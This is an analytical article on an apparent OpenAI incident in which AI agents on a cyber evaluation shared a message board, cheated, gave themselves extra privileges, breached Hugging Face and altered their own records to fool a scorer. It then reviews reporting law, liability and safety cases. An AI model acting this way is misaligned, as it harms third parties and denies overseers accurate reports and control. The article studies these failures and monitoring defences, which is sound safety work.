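The unsolved tasks may also differ from the impossible ones. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, well above the 22% that went unsolved. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, not the method, so some models may have obtained the flag for impossible tasks by another route.

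OpenAI could test the explanation by rerunning the evaluation without the unsolved tasks. It could also rerun it with those tasks but let agents report, without penalty, that a task can't be done. If that worked equally well, the problem would be the lack of an acceptable way to stop, which is easier to fix than finding every impossible task in advance.

### More reasoning and more training

OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products do, and it reports that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board. Since OpenAI set the limits, this comparison is close to an intervention. But OpenAI doesn't say whether agents with different limits had the same mix of models, tasks and starting times. Starting times matter because agents launched on 10 and 11 July could join a board that was already busy. The amount of reasoning an agent actually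 used is weaker evidence, because joining the board may have kept it working longer.

If longer reasoning did increase participation, it may have given agents more chances to find the board. Alternatively, agents may resort to worse methods after repeated failure, and OpenAI found that they often turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time. Measuring how often agents misbehave per hour of work would help distinguish these explanations, since a steady rate would favour the first and a rising rate would favour the second.

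OpenAI also reviewed millions of past attempts, including those from the training of the research model. Cheating and attempts to break out of the bounds of a task became more common during the training runs that contributed to that model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

The company attributes this behaviour to training that rewarded it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself extra privileges and changed the time.

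These cases show that training sometimes rewarded misbehaviour, and we would expect rising rates if those rewards had an effect. But the rise is only an association over time, and other things changed during training too. A more skilled model might find more ways around a restriction even if it were no more inclined to look for them. Later stages may also have contained more broken tasks. OpenAI could give the same broken tasks to saved copies of the model from different stages and count attempts as well as successes. That would rule out a change in the tasks as the explanation, but only retraining without the suspect rewards would test whether those rewards caused the increase.

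OpenAI has less evidence for its explanation of the messages. It believes the habit spread from training in which agents used an official tool to work together, but the report doesn't describe an experiment comparing agents with and without that training. The agents seem to have had some general tendency to communicate, since the agent that started the main board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier.

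### A hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It found that replacing the research set-up with the system prompt and scaffolding from one of its products could reduce the rate of misbehaviour by more than a factor of 100.

This is the only clear intervention among OpenAI's four findings, so it is the best evidence that changing something would have changed the behaviour. But because it changed the prompt and the harness together, it can't show how much each contributed, a limit it shares with the rollback of GPT-4o.

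The company calls the experiments preliminary. It credits the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and the harness from Codex, its programming tool, in another. It doesn't report the underlying rates, the number of runs, which model it tested, or whether the test included other agents and a message board. In July, more than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack, so a prompt that restrains an agent working alone might be less effective in a group.

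Wijk and colleagues report that the original instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail the task, so a simple lack of rules can't explain the July intrusion. The Codex prompt, by contrast, encourages a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. It may matter whether a rule is about what passes the task or what is harmful, and OpenAI could test this by changing only that part of the prompt.

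### Alarms before the attack

OpenAI also tested one of its current safeguards, a model that reviews risky actions, on records from the incident, and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It says its new monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Replaying records is a good way to test whether a monitor would raise an alarm, but it can't show how people would have responded.

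People had already responded to one alarm without stopping the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the internal service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders then rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had started new message boards by the next day.

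If OpenAI had kept ExploitGym switched off from late June until it had secured the environment, this attack would almost certainly not have happened. The decisions to continue and to resume were therefore but-for causes, and establishing this doesn't require understanding the network. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't realised how significant the message board was. The company now expects teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

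The report doesn't explain why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the evaluation. The reason matters because a new monitor would help little if staff misjudged its warnings too. OpenAI is reviewing its response procedures separately. When the National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Tempe crash, it examined comparable decisions in detail, including Uber's removal of the second operator.

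The earlier events also weaken OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't complete its training task tried to reach the internet. On 12 May, another left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet. The scale of the July attack was new, but impossible tasks, persistent agents and shared messages had been occurring together for two months.

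### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and read selected records, but had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected. To check how complete the set was, they picked messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

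OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which were already in the first set. In the combined set of about 1,300, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had posted them. They learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully altered some of their own records, which was one of their most important findings.

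At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained altered entries. All the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. But the investigators knew their search had missed some cases, and subtler changes would have been harder to find. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues say altered outputs appeared in the transcripts they were given. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different records from those transcripts, but the reports don't settle whether they do.

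Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they also made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given an innocent description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the model failed to make this clear. They didn't catch the model lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had. They also said nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time without AI help. A useful further check would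 be to have another company's model and some people analyse a random sample of the same transcripts.

The investigators couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't test explanations in the most direct way, by putting the model in the same situation with one thing changed. The agreed scope also excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the safeguards, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned repairs.

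OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it supplied computing credits worth roughly $400,000. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used. It also limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

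To their credit, the investigators also disclose in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would have been different if the investigators hadn't depended on companies' cooperation.

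### Answers or the scorer?

The two reports give different motives for the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

There is a strong argument for the second account. Within hours of starting the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had worked out and received full marks.

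The agents' ignorance of how OpenAI would score them may be another but-for cause. If they had known, many might have submitted their flags and stopped. They would still have cheated, but they would have had less reason to attack Hugging Face.

To study motives more systematically, Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 were interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail.

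The categories overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it. The agents in the sample all joined after others had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so the sample is better evidence of why the attack grew than of why it began. The search for a way into Hugging Face seems to have started on 9 July, when the agent that had founded the board found a restricted data set on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at similar tasks and asked the other agents for login details. Such records could have been useful either for finding solutions or for learning how the scorer treated them.

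Anyone with access to the models could test the two accounts. They could tell one group of agents accurately how the scorer works and run another group where no solutions are available online. If attacks fell mainly in the first group, learning about the scorer was probably the stronger motive. If OpenAI's account is right, attacks should fall more in the second. The result would also help in choosing a fix, because moving the solutions somewhere safer would do little to stop attacks aimed at studying the scorer.

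### What a fuller investigation would need

In July, before its researchers went to OpenAI, METR had proposed a more ambitious kind of investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were on, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested a narrower one first to establish basic facts.

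| What METR proposed | What its researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model; GPT-5.6 Sol available for analysis |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering slightly over 90% of activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
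| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| Ablations that remove parts of the training data | None; training was outside the scope |

The August investigation was therefore much better at establishing what the agents did than why they were disposed to do it. Six of its seven agreed questions resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test, ExploitGym, had contributed. That was a reasonable question, and the impossible tasks suggest that it had. But the agreement left out the question about training, so the only published evidence about training comes from OpenAI.

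Searching the training data would be the easier of the two missing steps. Outside investigators could use their own definitions of cheating to check whether it rose as OpenAI's curves show, and whether the tasks changed over the same period. An ablation would be a stronger test. OpenAI could retrain the research model without the attempts it had rewarded for breaking rules, then give both versions the same impossible tasks. If rule-breaking didn't drop, the result would be hard to interpret, because other training might have been enough to produce the habit. A large drop across several training runs would be much better evidence than anything in either report. OpenAI has kept copies of the model in restricted storage, so at least some of these experiments are still possible.

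Comparing companies would also help, because if other developers' agents behave the same way without having been trained to work together, OpenAI's collaboration tool can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for that work. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and link to an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. To make the comparison, investigators would need to know how each company trained its agents, which companies rarely publish.

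## What can law and safety assurance rest on without a full causal account?

The European Union, California and New York now have rules that require AI developers to report serious failures, and some of these rules also require an analysis of the cause. None expressly requires the developer to explain what happened inside the network, and the first deadlines are usually too short for that.

### Reporting a failure before anyone can explain it

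*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, to tell national authorities about serious incidents. These are failures that "directly or indirectly" lead to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The provider must report as soon as it has established "a causal link" between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". Even if it has established neither, it must report within 15 days of learning of the incident.

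This is a modest demand. If hospital software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it, the provider can use the patient's records to establish the link without knowing why the network made the error. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes until it has told the authorities. That rule could matter a great deal with neural networks, because retraining the failed network without keeping a copy destroys the best evidence.

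Article 73 has little practical effect for now, because it places a duty on providers of high-risk systems and the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the part of the AI Act that defines these systems and sets their requirements. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 itself seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, as the Omnibus doesn't list it among the postponed provisions. The postponed part also contains the duty to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

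A separate duty has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires a root cause analysis of each serious incident. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including inputs and any safeguard failures. A developer could apparently meet this requirement by identifying a malicious prompt and a filter that missed it. The code doesn't expressly require an account of the model's training or specify how strong the evidence for a cause must be.

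California's SB 53 requires a plain description of the incident but no analysis of its cause. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. A material contribution is easier to establish than a but-for cause. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has to judge whether the model's behaviour was deceptive to decide whether to report it, and a transcript alone may not be enough to tell.

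| Rule | Applies from | First report due | Required information about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 August 2026, but high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A likely link between system and harm, followed by an investigation |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 for the underlying duty | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A root cause analysis, due by the final report |
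| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None |

Explaining an incident can take longer than such deadlines allow, as it did with the Hugging Face intrusion, whether or not these rules would have covered it. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, a 72-hour deadline would have passed on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. Both reports on the causes came out later in August. The code of practice allows for this delay by letting developers submit updates and a final report up to 60 days after they resolve the incident.

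*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls the RAISE Act an important step and notes that it created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. But the paper points out that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so two companies could describe the same failure in ways that can't be compared. It also argues that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to reduce this problem. The transcripts that agents altered in July, apparently to fool an automated scorer, make this concern credible.

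The Omnibus may make comparison easier in Europe. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model will report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If the office sees similar failures at several companies, it can look for shared causes that no single company could identify.

### When a court may presume the cause

Someone injured by an AI system usually knows much less about it than its developer does. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the directive eases this burden in several ways, including by letting courts presume things the claimant can't reasonably prove.

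Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian who was in plain view. The claimant does not have to explain why the car's software misclassified the pedestrian. If the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage, the court must presume that the car was defective. Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage, if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

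A less obvious case might involve a patient whose cancer was missed by software that also gets many difficult scans right. Here the directive has a more general rule. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold, even after the company has disclosed its evidence:

1. The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.
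2. The claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely.

One example of such difficulty in the directive's preamble is a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. Under the preamble, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system's characteristics make the link harder to prove. A claimant who can show only that the software might have been at fault would still lose, because the second condition requires this to be likely.

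The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They put the burden of an unexplained failure on the party best able to investigate it, since the company can rerun the network on the patient's scan, which the patient can't do. But a presumption only settles who pays, so a court could order compensation without anyone learning whether to fix the training data or the scanner settings.

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. A network's opacity alone shouldn't be enough to establish the defence, because a company that can't explain why its network misses certain tumours may still have been able to discover by testing that it misses them.

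Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that requires the claimant to prove the defect and the causal link. A major update, including one that results from an AI system's continued learning, may count as a new product. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

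These presumptions would not help the loan applicant, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The European Commission had proposed another directive with a presumption of causation for fault-based claims, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Insurers have their own reasons to want causes investigated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim over an AI agent, and proposes mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. An insurer can set a price from past failure rates without knowing what caused the failures, but only if those rates predict future ones. Trout and colleagues doubt that they do, because agents are changing faster than insurers can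 collect claims data. They also note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce claims from many customers at once.

### What a safety case has to argue

In industries such as nuclear power, the operator often writes a safety case to help decide whether a system is safe enough to put into use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release.

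A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For a delivery robot, the main claim might be that it won't seriously injure anyone on a particular campus. The smaller claims might be that it detects people within ten metres, that it can stop within two, and that it stops if its sensors fail. A reviewer can then challenge each piece of evidence and ask whether the smaller claims together establish the main one.

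A safety claim always applies to stated conditions. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system, pictured as a border across a large causal diagram. The parts the designer is responsible for are inside, and the environment is outside. Engineers then specify the environmental conditions in which the system is supposed to be safe. If they draw the boundary too tightly, they will overlook risks they should have dealt with.

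Causal knowledge matters most when the conditions of use differ from those of the tests. Suppose a car's software fails to detect 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night, and 90% of its tests took place by day. Its failure rate in the tests is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. A customer who meets half of all pedestrians at night should expect 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.05%. The general formula is

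P\*(failure) = Σ P(failure | z) × P\*(z)

where z is the lighting, the sum covers every kind of lighting, and the star marks the new conditions.

This calculation is right only if lighting is the only relevant difference between the tests and the customer's roads. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when results from one setting can be recalculated for another. The analyst draws a causal diagram, marks every mechanism that may differ between the settings, and can then derive whether a valid formula exists and what to measure for it. The diagram itself can't be derived mathematically. Someone assessing the pneumonia detector who assumed that it used only the lungs in each image would have adjusted for patients' ages and illnesses but not for the hospital's metal markers. Networks with equal test scores can also fail differently in new conditions, so a diagram that suits one network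 may not suit its replacement.

### Three million trials without a failure

Engineers who don't understand a system's mechanism can still test it in the conditions where people will use it, but showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

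A thousand trials without a failure support a claim of no more than 3 failures in 1,000. If the system handled a million requests a day, it could still fail 3,000 times a day. To support a claim of no more than one failure in a million, engineers need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

Deaths are rare per mile driven, so it takes a lot of driving to measure how often self-driving cars cause them. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers in the US. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. A large commercial fleet could cover the distance much faster, but the public would be exposed to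 the cars before the test was complete.

Testing can't establish the very low failure rates people expect of aircraft. Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A common target for critical flight systems is one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

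In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* whether other evidence could make up the difference. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior beliefs. Suppose an assessor starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After 10,000 hours, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 10,000, but only about a 1% chance of lasting another million.

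An assessor can become much more confident only by starting with good reasons for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered several, including a simple design, experience with similar products and mathematical proofs, and concluded that none could justify the most extreme claims about software. A causal explanation of a neural network's behaviour would be a good reason for confidence, because it could rule out whole classes of failure that no tester had checked for. Without one, a developer has to make more modest claims.

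Even modest claims depend on three million trials being representative, independent and relevant to the version people will use. An update may introduce new failures, and then testers have to restart the count. A model that can detect tests may also behave differently in use, in which case more tests of the same kind won't help. Testers can find failures faster by searching for difficult cases, as the studies of simulated crashes did. But if a search finds nothing, the 3/n formula doesn't apply, because the cases weren't a random sample of normal use.

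### Is it enough that a system works?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so doctors who trusted a plausible mechanism over careful trials would sometimes harm their patients. London therefore thinks it is a mistake to insist that AI be explainable if that makes it less accurate. He would require developers to show that a system is reliable for a specific task, and would limit its use to that task.

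London's examples make a good case against requiring a mechanism, but they don't show that medicine can do without causal evidence. A randomised trial is an intervention, since some patients get the drug and others don't, and it can establish that the drug works even if nobody knows how.

Researchers can test AI systems in the same way. In Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, doctors read half the women's breast X-rays with the help of AI, and two doctors read the other half's in the usual way. Doctors detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group. This is strong evidence about what happens when a clinic introduces that software. A good score on stored images would be much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how doctors would respond to the software's advice.

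Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the opposite case in the same year, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She wanted developers to use interpretable models, which people can follow directly, and objected to adding a second program to explain an opaque one. If the explanation always matched the model, the model would be unnecessary, and if it matched 90% of the time, it would be wrong about one case in ten. She also thought people exaggerate how much accuracy they would lose by using a simple model. In predicting whether defendants in Florida would be arrested again, a few rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial score. A mistyped figure is also much easier to catch with a short list of rules than with a secret score that takes many more inputs.

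A model can predict reliably and still be unsafe to use. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. Rich Caruana and colleagues recalled in 2015 that a neural network was the most accurate, but that a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real because hospitals had treated asthma patients more intensively, so fewer of them died. Sending them home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that they couldn't see.

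More test data from the same hospitals would not have revealed this danger, because the prediction was correct as long as nobody acted on it. A randomised trial would have revealed it, but only by harming patients. People with medical knowledge noticed the danger before anyone was harmed, because the rule was in a form they could read.

Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest for decisions such as loans, where the inputs are a few meaningful figures and a simple model may do as well as a complex one. When it does, a lender has little excuse for using an opaque model. The case is much weaker for language models and agents, because no existing interpretable model can do the same work, so the choice is between relying on evidence of performance and not using the system at all. That evidence is a reasonable basis for using a system if mistakes are limited and quickly visible, and if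 the developer has measured performance in the conditions of use. It is a poor basis for claims about rare disasters, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave.

### Safeguards outside the network

A developer can instead argue that the system will be safe even if the network fails. A hospital might connect a dosing program that contains a neural network to a pump that physically can't deliver more than a safe amount. Engineers can analyse the pump with ordinary methods, and the safety case doesn't depend on explaining why the network might set too high a dose. For an AI agent, comparable safeguards include restricted permissions, isolation from the internet, monitors that can stop a run, and human approval for risky actions.

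Safeguards can also make testing feasible. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, its isolation fails to stop 1 in 1,000 of those attempts, and a monitor misses 1 in 10 of the attempts that get through. If the failures are independent, harm occurs once in ten million tasks. Testing that rate directly would take about 30 million tasks, but testers could support the isolation figure with about 3,000 realistic attacks.

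The combined rate holds only if the safeguards fail independently. If the agents able to escape isolation are also the ones able to fool the monitor, the monitor adds no protection and the rate is one in a million. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several separately written programs and comparing their answers. In an earlier experiment, Knight and Leveson had tested 27 versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. To know whether safeguards share a weakness, engineers need some causal knowledge of how each one fails, even if they don't need to understand the network.

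A safety case also has to include the people who respond to alarms. The June alarm at OpenAI did little good because the staff on call let the evaluation continue. The test attacks must also be at least as inventive as what the model could devise, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve. External safeguards are therefore a good basis for assurance when the harmful actions are few and easy to block. They are less useful for a system that gives advice, because any barrier strict enough to stop all bad advice would probably stop much good advice too.

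### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. These would ideally be full safety cases, which the paper calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that its safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in new ways at each level of capability.

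The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines, several of which address causes suspected in the July intrusion. Developers should check, by hand and with AI agents, that training tasks don't reward cheating. They should test the isolation by having copies of the model saved during training attack it, and fix any gaps. They should track whether models recognise tests, and halt training if that recognition passes a set level. Monitors should be able to pause a run automatically. Developers should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, which would have helped the August investigators. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need further arguments before using or releasing the model.

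In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Thezvi lists the organisational steps, which include approval by senior managers, a chance for staff to record dissent, a search for the root cause of each incident and public disclosure afterwards. He thinks fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of present practice, but doubts that this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This would help find causes, because failed attempts are far more common than disasters and investigators can study them before anyone is harmed.

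He also worries about safety cases built by listing risks, because such a case can address every risk on the list and still miss one that isn't there. After the first Comet crash, engineers drew up a list that left out fatigue in the cabin, and they understood metal far better than anyone understands large models.

Long makes the more basic objection that safety engineering can't simply be applied to highly capable AI, because its first steps already raise unsolved scientific questions about agents. In the July intrusion, for example, a system boundary drawn around one agent and its task would have left out the message board. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity researcher Andrea Baronchelli cites his research showing that testing agents one at a time can't always predict how they will behave in a group.

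Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted on the same page, warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem. He wants research into the mechanisms behind such behaviour and evidence that any improvement extends beyond those tests. He also wants independent oversight, because a company that writes and approves its own safety case has an interest in the result.

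OpenAI has since taken some steps in that direction. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company says it has introduced safety cases and now trains frontier models without live internet access. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least certain that a model will behave as intended. Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining four claims, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

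- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first claim is about a cause in training, which was outside the scope of the August investigation. Apollo will have access to relevant training data and copies of models saved during training, so it may be able to test the claim itself. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo may explain how such removals limit what readers can judge. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

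The Greek news site InfoCom reported on 1 December that OpenAI now wants every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI would define the levels partly by models' perplexity when predicting text. Its chief scientist accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
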